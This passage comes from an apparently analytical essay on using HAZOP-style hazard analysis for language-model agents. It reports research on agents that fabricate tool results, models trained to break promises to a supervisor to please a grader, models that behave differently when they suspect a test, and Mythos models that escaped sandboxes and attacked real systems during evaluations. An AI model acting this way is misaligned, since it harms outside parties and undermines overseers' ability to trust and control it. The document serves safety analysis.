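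*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model judged that a stored item had led the agent to fail in 52% of these cases. It judged the item to be wrong in 20% of cases, while in the other 32% the agent had applied a valid item in the wrong situation, misused it, or overlooked a better one. On these figures, a reviewer who rejected every false item would still have missed more than half of the failures linked to memory.

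An automatic reviewer could make matters worse. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answered questions from a memory store and wrote their answers back to it. When false records were already in the majority, a consistency check on new records raised their share to 99.3% with every model.

A team therefore needs safeguards when the agent reads memory as well as when it writes to it, and a way to trace a bad note to its source. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session wrote each memory, and an option to restore an earlier version. The log would help the team find the source of a bad note, but not every later action that the note influenced. For the calendar agent, the scaffold could store the user's exact words and the date with each note, and block any move that relies on permission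 from an earlier session until the user confirms it.

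## Faults that start in the model and appear in its tool calls and outputs

An investigator who finds a wrong tool call in a log can't attribute it to the model until they have ruled out the instructions, the tools, the stored notes and the scaffold. Researchers can avoid this problem by damaging the model on purpose and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Two flipped bits in one weight

Hardware faults sometimes flip bits in stored data. The graphics processors that run language models can correct one flipped bit in a stored value, but may not be able to correct two at once. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested what such a two-bit error does to an agent. For each faulted run, they picked one of the model's billions of weights at random and flipped two of its bits. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run, while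 the scaffold, tools and simulated environment had no faults.

They completed 6,814 runs of 218 tasks, with a fault in more than 4,300 of the runs. The tasks came from three benchmarks: HomeBench, in which a model writes commands for smart-home devices; AgentDojo, in which agents use tools over several steps and some of the text they read contains an attacker's instructions; and Agentic Misalignment, in which the model makes decisions that could do serious harm. The faults appeared in three main ways.

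| How the fault surfaced | Closest SHARD guideword | Can the scaffold detect it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token storm: the model repeats one token, a word or fragment of a word, until it reaches the length limit | Omission, because no usable message arrives | Yes | No affected run completed its task |
| Malformed tool call | Coarse wrong value | Yes, with the schema | 3.3% to 25.9% of affected runs still completed the task, depending on the model |
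| Valid tool call with the wrong content | Subtle wrong value | Not from the call's form | The agent carried on as normal |

Some agents recovered from malformed calls by noticing that the change they wanted had not happened and issuing a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's schema and reformatted it. Token storms were always fatal, partly because AgentDojo's scaffold ends a run when the model's turn contains no valid action.

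For the third row, Rubey and colleagues give examples, including a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and a misdirected escalation, but don't report how often these faults occur. The examples confirm that damage inside the model can produce a tool call that is fluent and valid but wrong.

The flipped bits probably did not cause most of the malformed calls from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the three models. It produced malformed calls in 61.4% of its faulted runs, but the paper gives no rate for clean runs, and the model completed more of its AgentDojo tasks with faults (57.0%) than without (51.0%).

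On average, the faults did modest damage, with accuracy on HomeBench falling from 75.6% to 71.4%. They had a larger effect on the amount of output, which rose by 38.0% across the three benchmarks in faulted runs of the main model, Qwen3.6-27B. Token storms accounted for 96.0% of the extra output, so a scaffold that stopped a model after a few hundred repeated tokens would avoid most of it.

Averages can hide a dangerous fault, though. Across all the random faults, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo barely changed. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had let an attack succeed and ran the model with that fault on the whole benchmark. The attack success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in tasks set in the messaging program Slack. The damaged model still completed 58.0% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56.0% before, so a test of its usefulness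 would not have revealed the fault. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so it is not typical.

On Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% of runs for Qwen3.6-27B but fell slightly for the other two models. Rubey and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of faults from ordinary variation between runs will take more rigorous statistics.

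A damaged weight is an unusually easy cause for a HAZOP team to handle. Nobody assigned the weight a function, but the file that the developer released records its intended value. An operator could find the damage by comparing the weights in memory with that file, without understanding what the weight does. The worksheet could then list "corrupted weight" as a cause and a regular integrity check as the safeguard. The team could choose this safeguard without being able to explain how the flipped bits led to the misread number.

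### What a wrong but valid argument does

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured what happens when a tool call has the right format but contains a wrong value, an error that Rubey and colleagues did not count. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In the faulted runs, software intercepted the first tool call after the model had written it and replaced one argument. For example, it changed London to Manchester in a weather request, or replaced one patient's identifier with another's, so the agent received a genuine result for the wrong city or patient.

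The model did not make these errors itself, so the experiment shows only the effects of wrong arguments that reach a tool, not how often models write them. Gurram paired each faulted run with a clean run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models.

| Pairs compared | Error rate, clean runs | Error rate, faulted runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5) |
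| The 376 in which the faulted run called at least one tool and no call failed validation | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points (38.4 to 51.0) |

The smaller group gives a better idea of the harm when nothing else goes wrong, but Gurram selected it based on what happened in the faulted runs, so he treats that comparison as descriptive. The high error rate in clean runs is partly due to the scaffold, whose prompt left out the tools' schemas. When Gurram added them in a further test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. All the models are old by late-2026 standards.

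In 286 pairs, the agent succeeded in the clean run and failed in the faulted one. In 157 of these, it never repeated the call with the correct argument. The weather report for Manchester looks like any other, so nothing prompts the agent to try again.

This deviation is a "wrong value", and a team could analyse it further by listing each tool's arguments and asking what would happen if one were wrong. When the user's request contains the right value, a program could detect the error by comparing, for example, the city in the request with the city in the call. Such a check separated faulted from clean runs in Gurram's data, though he points out that the way he inserted the errors partly guaranteed this. The check would not help when the request doesn't state the value, as in "the supplier we used last spring", and it would not show why a model wrote the wrong name.

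A team that measures these consequences needs a reliable way to score the results. Gurram's main method recalculated what the correct tool call would have returned and compared the agent's answer with that. When he had three language models judge the same pairs instead, their scores showed an increase in errors of only 2.5 points. They compared each answer with a stored description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contains no temperature to check. A team that relied on those scores might have entered "minor" in the consequences column.

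### Reports of tool calls that never ran

Gurram also counted how often an agent reported a tool result when no tool had run. The fabrications that Kaynar and colleagues studied, by contrast, followed a faulty tool response. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3, another small open model. These are minimum figures, because the automatic rule that produced them missed about a third of the cases that a judging model flagged.

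Judging by the logs, the scaffold contributed to this hazard as well as the model. Among the commercial models, 469 runs contained no executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The scaffold's parser gave priority to the final answer and ended the run, so the tool call never ran and the user received a result the model had made up. When Gurram ran Qwen2.5-14B through an interface designed for tool calls, the share of its runs that called a tool rose from 61% to 93.5%.

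A HAZOP would handle this fault well if the team had drawn the parser as a separate node. Applying "omission" to the flow from the parser to the tool would lead the team to ask what the user is told if the call never runs. Applying "as well as" to the model's output would lead them to consider an output that contains both a call and an answer. They could then read the parser's code to see how it handles such an output. A simple repair is to have the scaffold stop the model once it has written a call, or reject an answer that arrives with a call that hasn't run.

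The model still contributes to the fault. Under the same parser, GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs and fabricated nothing. The worksheet should therefore list two causes, the parser's rule and the model's tendency to write an answer before it has the data. The team can measure that tendency but can't explain it from the code, as it can the parser's rule.

Fabrication can also mislead a team that is testing for something else. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 paired faulted runs, so there was almost never a call to corrupt. In an earlier version of Gurram's analysis, it therefore appeared to reject 95% of the corrupted arguments, which would have made it the most robust model in the group. A team should check that a fault reached the agent before recording that the agent tolerates it.

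### A learned tendency to side with the grader

Training can also give a model a harmful tendency. No integrity check would find it, because the weights in memory match those in the file the developer released.

Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this teaches a model to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two aims when the grader rewards the behaviour the developers want, because both aims produce the same outputs.

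The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what the model believed. They took checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They then trained two versions of each checkpoint further on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. Both versions were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

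| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than the unaltered model. The gap between the two versions, which grew nearly fivefold, is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

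A second set of tests used harmless preferences in coding style, such as which kind of loop to write. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, the result changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that training increased attention to graders in particular. Extra training on cheating in tests raised a different model's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points; that model was gpt-oss-120b.

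These figures come from checkpoints that had no safety training, so they don't measure the o3 that OpenAI released. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning can create the tendency, but weaker evidence of its strength in any finished product.

In a HAZOP, the fault would appear in the submitted code and in any message about the promise. If the design intent includes keeping such promises, a team could describe the deviation with the guide word "other than", since the agent does something other than what it promised. But the late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so a team that tested it only under that condition would have recorded a mostly reliable agent.

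The experiment identified a cause, in that changing one belief changed the behaviour. A HAZOP team would struggle to do the same, because it would need two specially trained copies of the model and a guess about which belief to vary. Højmark and colleagues considered the simpler option of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may treat such a statement as a test. They show gpt-5.5 doing this and submitting the code that the user would prefer. The model's written reasoning is also an unreliable substitute. In their targeted evaluations, two checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39% to 42%.

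### Actions outside the sandbox

Other learned tendencies, such as leaving a sandbox, show up directly in tool calls. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to limit what an agent's commands can reach. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, but without Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to leave its sandbox in controlled tests.

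A sandbox that an agent can leave is a failed safeguard, but the gap does not cause the agent to leave, so the model is still the source of the action. The deviation fits SHARD's guideword "commission". An action is easy to check against the design intent if someone has listed the credentials and folders that belong to the task. A team could therefore have foreseen this hazard from a blank worksheet, and the scaffold could log or block every case. A fall in escapes between model versions does not by itself show what changed inside the model, but it does mean that a worksheet entry based on one version may be wrong for the next.

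The behaviour also occurs outside Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reported that an outside partner saw an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, and rated the incident as low severity. A more serious case occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5, an earlier version still, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

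AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, so the tools worked as configured. In HAZOP terms, the declared graph ended at the simulated network, but the permitted graph included the whole internet. Applying the guideword "Commission" to the network tool would have led analysts to ask what happens if the agent contacts a real system.

Finding the cause took a separate investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications for that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An analyst who copied the model's stated reason into the "cause" column would therefore have recorded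 a claim that the model's own answers contradicted. The investigation found similar results in models from other companies.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These incidents therefore belong partly with the input faults. A worksheet would need separate rows for the misleading instruction, the open connection and the model's decision to continue.

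These incidents also show that a recorded deviation can go unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, in August, when it examined a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity.

### Tests that the model recognises

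Most evidence about learned tendencies comes from tests, and newer models often suspect they are being tested. Monitoring agents in ordinary use can partly make up for this. However, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's testing that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

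A short calculation shows why this matters for a worksheet. Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $r_s$ the rate of bad actions in those runs, and $r_n$ the rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$r = q\,r_s + (1-q)\,r_n$$

so the rate among unsuspecting runs can be as high as $r/(1-q)$. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model acts badly in 3% of test runs and suspects a test in 95% of them. The rate without suspicion could then be anything from zero to $0.03/0.05 = 60\%$. When suspicion is that common, a low overall rate is good evidence about how the model acts when it suspects a test, but by itself it places little limit on how the model acts when it does not.

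A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) draws on Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judging model then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judging model found such a link in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because 43% is the share of transcripts with an affected choice, and some of those choices may have been harmless. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its argument that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

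A model that suspects it is in a test or simulation may behave worse as well as better. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of a simulation. A test that a model recognises could therefore understate or exaggerate a hazard.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An alignment failure means that the model does not act as its developers intend. The recommendation is sensible for a HAZOP too, because a deviation that occurs in a test is one the agent can produce, whatever the model believed at the time. A clean result deserves less weight, so a team that enters "did not occur in testing" beside a deviation should also record how often the model suspected a test, and leave the row open until logs from ordinary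 use support the same conclusion.

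## Whether interface deviations cover hazards from inside the model

A HAZOP team could claim complete coverage without ever seeing inside the model. A deployed model affects the world only through its tool calls, notes and messages, so any harm it causes must pass through one of these flows. A team that has listed every flow and applied every guideword to each has therefore examined every route by which the model could cause harm.

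The premise that harm from inside the model must pass through a listed interface is nearly right. It fails when the list leaves out a route, such as the open internet connection through which Mythos 5 reached real systems. A team might also forget outputs that don't look like actions, such as the written reasoning that engineers read when they debug an agent, but it can add these to the diagram. Harm from inaction also fits the premise, because the deviation "omission" covers it.

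Even a complete list of interfaces covers only the places where harm could come out, while a HAZOP worksheet is supposed to list hazards. To record a hazard, the team also needs a design intent that the harmful flow violates and a cause that someone can address. On the kerosene line, "high flow" violates a preset rate, and the team can guard against the controller fault that causes it. When a model writes an email, the team knows where any harm would come out, but may not have a precise intent to compare the email with or a cause to address.

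*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proves a result that explains the difficulty with intent. If two situations look identical to a checker but only one is acceptable, the checker must be wrong about one of them. Suppose the office assistant tells a user, "You can cancel this contract without a fee." The message is the same whether or not it is true, so no check on the message alone can be reliable. A checker that also read the contract might do better, but it would have to interpret the contract, which the model may have failed to do correctly.

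### Three kinds of model-originated hazard

Huang also analysed 456 recorded runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with their phone service. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Huang combined the benchmark's own score with 20 rules taken from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide, and other automatic checks. The runs include an example of each of three kinds of hazard, which differ in what an analyst would need in order to notice them.

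| Kind of hazard | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-call violation | The agent reads that a line's contract has ended, then restores the line, which the policy forbids | The restoration call and the stored contract record |
| Sequence hazard | The agent works for 107 steps on a fault with six causes; each action has support in what it has read, but the run still fails | The run as a whole |
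| Compliant hazard | The agent reads twice that a customer has data left, then sells the customer more | None of the 20 rules |

HAZOP works well for single-call violations. A team applying the guide word "commission" to the restoration call would ask when the agent must not restore a line. The agent broke the rule against such restorations in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it measured only the outcome.

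Sequence hazards are harder to find because each worksheet row covers only one flow. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines the problem as a run in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the whole run violates a safety property. In its example, an agent reads an internal document that contains login credentials and then sends an email. Both actions are allowed, but together they can leak the credentials.

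A scaffold that keeps the right record can turn some sequence hazards into single-call violations. The rule against restoring a line after its contract has ended covers the whole run, but Huang shows that it is equivalent to checking, at each restoration, for an earlier record that the contract ended. This doesn't work for a rule such as "run a diagnostic after every repair", because a check can refuse a call but can't make the agent perform a missing one.

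In the compliant example, the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes. The agent told the customer that there was plenty left, then charged two dollars for another gigabyte. The policy limited the size of a top-up and required the agent to check the price and the customer's usage first. The agent complied, but no rule required it to act on what it found. Huang caught the error by adding a requirement that a top-up follow a reading showing the allowance is used up. With that requirement in the design intent, the same error becomes a single-call violation.

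Plausible but wrong advice is often hard to handle this way. A team can write "advice must be correct" as the intent of the final message, which makes the false statement about the cancellation fee a deviation. But a program checking that requirement has nothing to compare the message with. The requirement also wouldn't cover advice that misleads by selecting true facts. Huang treats such selection as a failure that can't be decided with any of the methods in the study, because someone must first write down what the agent should have included.

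Together, the benchmark score and the automatic checks flagged 407 of the 456 runs. Most of the flagged runs broke a written rule, but that share depends partly on what the rules made it possible to check. The other 49 runs may be fine, or they may contain hazards that break no written rule and that nobody has thought to describe.

### What a team can write under "cause"

In SHARD, an analyst must study the component that produced a flow to find the causes of its deviation. Pumfrey adapted prompts for this from fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its causes. Primary causes are faults in the flow itself, including its source. Secondary causes come from elsewhere, such as bad inputs to the source. Command causes arise when a working source receives the wrong instruction or runs at the wrong time. The table applies these prompts to a wrongly restored phone line.

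| Prompt | Possible entry | How a team could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Primary: transport fails | The parser changed the call | Read the scaffold's code |
| Primary: the source is faulty | The model produced the call | No design to read |
| Secondary: wrong inputs | The contract record was missing or wrong | Read the log |
| Secondary: hardware fault | A flipped bit changed a weight | Compare the weights with the released file |
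| Command: wrong control or timing | The scaffold loaded the wrong policy or ran the model too soon | Read the scaffold's code |

A team could investigate four of the five rows in the cause column, and each might lead to a repair. But if the contract record and policy in the log are correct, and the code and hardware are sound, only the second row remains, which is that the model produced the call.

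Pumfrey notes that in ordinary software, a fault in the source is always a design or coding fault, such as an endless loop. A programmer can find the loop, correct it and explain why it will not recur. A model's developer could retrain the model or reword the policy, which might stop the agent from restoring expired lines. The developer could only find out by running the agent again, and a successful run would not show why the earlier version had failed.

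The missing entry also affects the rest of the worksheet. SHARD separates the deviations that guidewords suggest from expected deviations, for which analysts have found a credible cause. If they find no credible cause for a deviation, they need not design protection against it, provided they record why they set it aside. This keeps the work manageable, because guidewords suggest many deviations that can't happen.

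When the source is a model, the search for causes no longer filters out deviations, because "the model produced it" is a credible cause of almost anything. Four of the calendar agent's nine flows leave the model, which gives 24 cells with six guidewords. The search would eliminate none of the cells that make sense. A team could also make the opposite and worse mistake of setting a deviation aside because nobody could explain how the model would produce it. People rarely know how a language model produces an output, so failing to find a mechanism is no evidence that the deviation is impossible.

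### Failure rules for an unconstrained component

Safety engineers' notations for tracing failures through a system show more exactly how an opaque node affects an analysis. One of the earliest is Fenelon's Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation (FPTN), from the 1990s. In Pumfrey's description, each module is a box with incoming failures on the left and outgoing failures on the right, each marked with a letter for its type. The line $D{:}o = A{:}t \;\&\; B{:}t$ means that output $D$ is missing (an omission, $o$) when inputs $A$ and $B$ both have timing failures ($t$). A box can also list failures that the module handles or generates itself.

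Wallace's Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC), published in 2005, builds on this idea. *FI4FA* (Gallina and Punnekkat, 2011) describes it as a technique for automatically calculating the failure behaviour of a system from that of its components. An analyst writes rules for each component, and a program passes failures along the connections until the results stop changing. A component can create a failure, pass it on, transform it into another type, or absorb it.

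Conmy and Bate (2010), in *Component-Based Safety Analysis of FPGAs*, applied FPTC to a chip with thousands of logic cells that engineers can configure for different tasks. A flip-flop, a common component, copies its input to its output when a clock signal arrives. If the data is correct but the clock is late, the output is stale, so the flip-flop transforms a timing failure into a value failure. Other components absorb errors. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so if both should be 0 and one flips to 1, the output is still 0.

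The chip in Conmy and Bate's case study controlled a water pump and gas alarms in a mine. It was complicated, but the design files listed its components, which fell into only five types. Components of the same type had the same basic failure patterns, so five sets of rules were enough to trace faults through the whole circuit. A HAZOP team has to analyse a language model from its edges. Conmy and Bate criticise an earlier analysis that looked at a chip's faults only at its edges, because this forced pessimistic assumptions about what happened inside.

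FPTC uses an underscore for "any input, faulty or not" and an asterisk for "no failure". With SHARD's six failure classes, the only safe rule for an unconstrained model is:

$$\_ \;\rightarrow\; \{*,\ \text{omission},\ \text{commission},\ \text{early},\ \text{late},\ \text{coarse value},\ \text{subtle value}\}$$

In the calendar agent, five flows enter the model and four leave it. If each flow is either correct or in one of the six failure classes, there are $7^5 = 16{,}807$ combinations of inputs and $7^4 = 2{,}401$ combinations of outputs. The model's design doesn't rule out any pairing of an input combination with an output combination, so the single rule above has to represent every pairing.

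Under this rule, improving the model's inputs does not change the calculated set of possible failures. If engineers improve `list_events` so that it never omits an event, the agent should make fewer mistakes, but the set stays the same because the model can still turn a correct list into a wrong email. Components after the model can change the set. For example, a schema check turns a coarse wrong value into an omission by blocking the call, but it lets a subtle wrong value through. The calculus is still useful for finding which failures no later component would stop.

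The rule describes what is possible, and real models fail far less often than it allows. FPTC cannot express this because it assumes that a component always responds to a given input in the same way, whereas a language model can produce different outputs from the same context. Gallina, Dimov and Punnekkat, in *Fuzzy-enabled Failure Behaviour Analysis for Dependability Assessment of Networked Systems*, call this assumption unrealistic even for ordinary networks. They attach a degree of belief to each outcome. In their example, when a sender receives correct input, the degree of belief is 0.2 that it behaves normally, 0.5 that it sends its message late, and 0.65 that it sends an incomplete message. These numbers need not add up to one, because they measure how well each description fits, not how probable it is.

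A team could fill in such numbers for a model from fault-injection experiments, such as the one in which Kaynar and colleagues measured how often truncated tool results led to fabrication. But one number would have to cover every truncated result, and the model may handle a truncated list of meetings very differently from a truncated table of revenue. The number's accuracy would then depend on how well the team's tests represented the agent's actual work.

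### How much testing would replace a cause

The calendar agent's worksheet has 54 cells, far fewer than the model's possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{4000}$ made sense, $10^{1000}$ would remain. A deviation in any cell might occur in some of these contexts and not in others.

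Random sampling avoids going through them all. If an agent fails in a proportion $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $p = 0.0001$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

About 30,000 runs without a failure would therefore be enough, however many inputs are possible. This is feasible for an agent that is cheap to run in a simulated environment. But the runs must be a random sample of the conditions the agent will meet in use. A busy service would still need a stricter limit, because at 100,000 runs a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means ten failures a day.

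Existing test sets are much smaller. The telecom agent did not break the rule against making more than one tool call in a message in any of the 456 runs. But these runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task resemble each other. Huang treats the tasks as the independent units and calculates that the true rate of violations could be as high as 2.6%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 by the same method would take more than 260 times as many tasks.

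A team also cannot get a larger sample by counting each step of a long run as a separate test, so a run of 100 tool calls is still one test. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on the context before it, which breaks the independence that standard statistical methods assume.

The figure of 30,000 runs also assumes that no failure occurs. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers this case and uses a confidence interval that allows for some failures. By its formula, the team would need about 77,000 runs for 95% confidence. The formula is approximate when failures are so few, but the order of magnitude is right.

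Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. The benchmark's score marked only 8 of the 30 wrongly restored lines as failures. With a score that missed the same share, 30,000 apparently clean runs would support an upper limit of about 1 in 2,700 on the failure rate. The problem is worse for compliant hazards, because every such run would count as a success under the written rules.

Even when an agent fails every test, the safety claim those results support depends on its scaffold. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Evaluators start the agent at each stage in turn and record whether it completes that stage. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators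 can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task over 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. A scaffold that saves notes between sessions could move an agent towards the second, riskier case.

These calculations also assume that success rates in use are no higher than in testing, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not check this assumption. They show why average rates are not enough, using an example where one hidden condition decides whether every attempt succeeds. If the condition is present 1% of the time, each of two stages has a 1% success rate when tested separately. Multiplying the rates suggests that the agent completes both stages 0.01% of the time, but the true figure is 1%. Knowing the cause would have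 revealed the link between the stages. The assumption can also fail if users change how they work or if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

### The comparison with human operators

Defenders of HAZOP can reply that it has never required a full understanding of every part. Analysts apply it to operating procedures and to messages between people and robots without a full account of how the people work internally. If "the operator opens the wrong valve" is an acceptable row in a worksheet, "the model calls the wrong tool" should be too.

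The reply is right that an opaque node does not disqualify a system from study. But a HAZOP team usually knows a lot about why operators make mistakes. Two valves may look alike, a shift may be too long, or a procedure may list its steps in a confusing order. Each suggests a remedy, such as a clearer label or a shorter shift. The team can also interview operators, who may be wrong about their own reasons but can often point out what confused them, such as an unclear label.

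Researchers are building similar knowledge about models. A team could already replace "the model produced it" with a known tendency, such as writing an answer before the tool has run. That entry is more useful because it suggests a repair to the parser. However, this tendency varied widely between the models in Gurram's experiment. A model's account of its own reasons is also a poor guide, as the investigation of Mythos 5 found.

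Scale also matters, because ten thousand copies of an agent share one set of weights, and a context that misleads one copy is likely to mislead many. Human operators differ in habits and training, so the others may not repeat one operator's mistake. So although the comparison with operators supports including the model as a node, it does not justify treating errors across copies as independent.

### What "other than" can find

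Another reply relies on the guideword "other than", which fits any output that departs from its intent, so no deviation can escape the list.

This makes the list complete by definition, but that is little help in a meeting. Pumfrey describes an older classification of computer failures that also ends in a catch-all. Its narrower classes, such as omission and timing, sit inside broader ones, and the broadest, "Byzantine", includes every possible failure of a component. An analyst could correctly write that an email might suffer a Byzantine failure, but nobody would learn from that what to look for.

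A fairer test is whether the guideword would lead a team to a hazard it had missed. It probably would for the needless top-up. To discuss a top-up "other than" as intended, the team would first have to agree on what a top-up is for. Someone would answer that it is for customers who have run out of data, which is the missing requirement. The policy already required the agent to check usage, so the team would have had a strong hint.

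"Other than" would probably help less with the false advice about the cancellation fee. The team would easily think of "the advice is wrong", but the office assistant can give advice on any document in the company's files, and the guideword would not show which ones it is likely to misread. The team would also have to realise unaided that advice can mislead through a selection of true facts. The guideword is still worth applying because it makes the team state what a flow is for. Whether it then finds a hazard depends on who is on the team, so an entry for every flow is not evidence that they found every hazard.

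### Safeguards that need no cause

The best reply is that a safeguard can work even if nobody knows why the failure happens. A relief valve protects a vessel from high pressure whatever the cause. Huang tested a similar safeguard for the telecom agent, a gate that refuses a tool call if the log already contains a record of an ended contract. When Huang replayed the 30 wrongful restorations through the gate, it rejected all of them without any information about the model's reasons.

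For this hazard, a gate is better than any amount of testing because it covers every run, including those no tester thought of. The guarantee holds only if every restoration call goes through the gate, the gate keeps the earlier records, and nothing changes between the check and the action. Engineers can verify these conditions in the scaffold's code. The gate also relies on the contract record being correct, since it has no access to the contract itself.

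Pumfrey warns that a component can only very rarely remove a deviation completely. Here, the gate's refusal turns a wrong action into a missing one, so the worksheet needs another row for what the agent does next. The agent might explain the refusal to the customer, or it might report that the line is working. The replay can't show which it would do, because the recorded run contains no refusal.

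Gates do little about compliant hazards, where there is no written rule to enforce. Pumfrey names voters as the only components that can generally stop a deviation completely. A voter compares the outputs of several channels and discards the one that differs. In principle, a scaffold could ask three copies of a model for the same advice and use the majority answer. If each copy were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong in about 0.03% of cases.

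Copies of one model are unlikely to make errors independently. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* notes that safety layers built on the same underlying model have linked failures. If all three copies misread the same contracts, the majority would still be wrong 1% of the time, so voting would not reduce errors. A team that doesn't know why the model misreads a contract can't work out in advance which of the two figures is closer to the actual error rate. It would have to measure that rate on contracts for which someone already knows the right answer.

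## Dividing the model itself into smaller nodes

When a node is too large to analyse, a HAZOP team can usually split it. If a team could split a language model into parts with known functions, it could apply guidewords to each part and might be able to write something more specific in the "cause" column than "the model produced the error". The candidates for such parts are the model's layers, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and the features that researchers find in its internal activity.

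### Layers of a vision model

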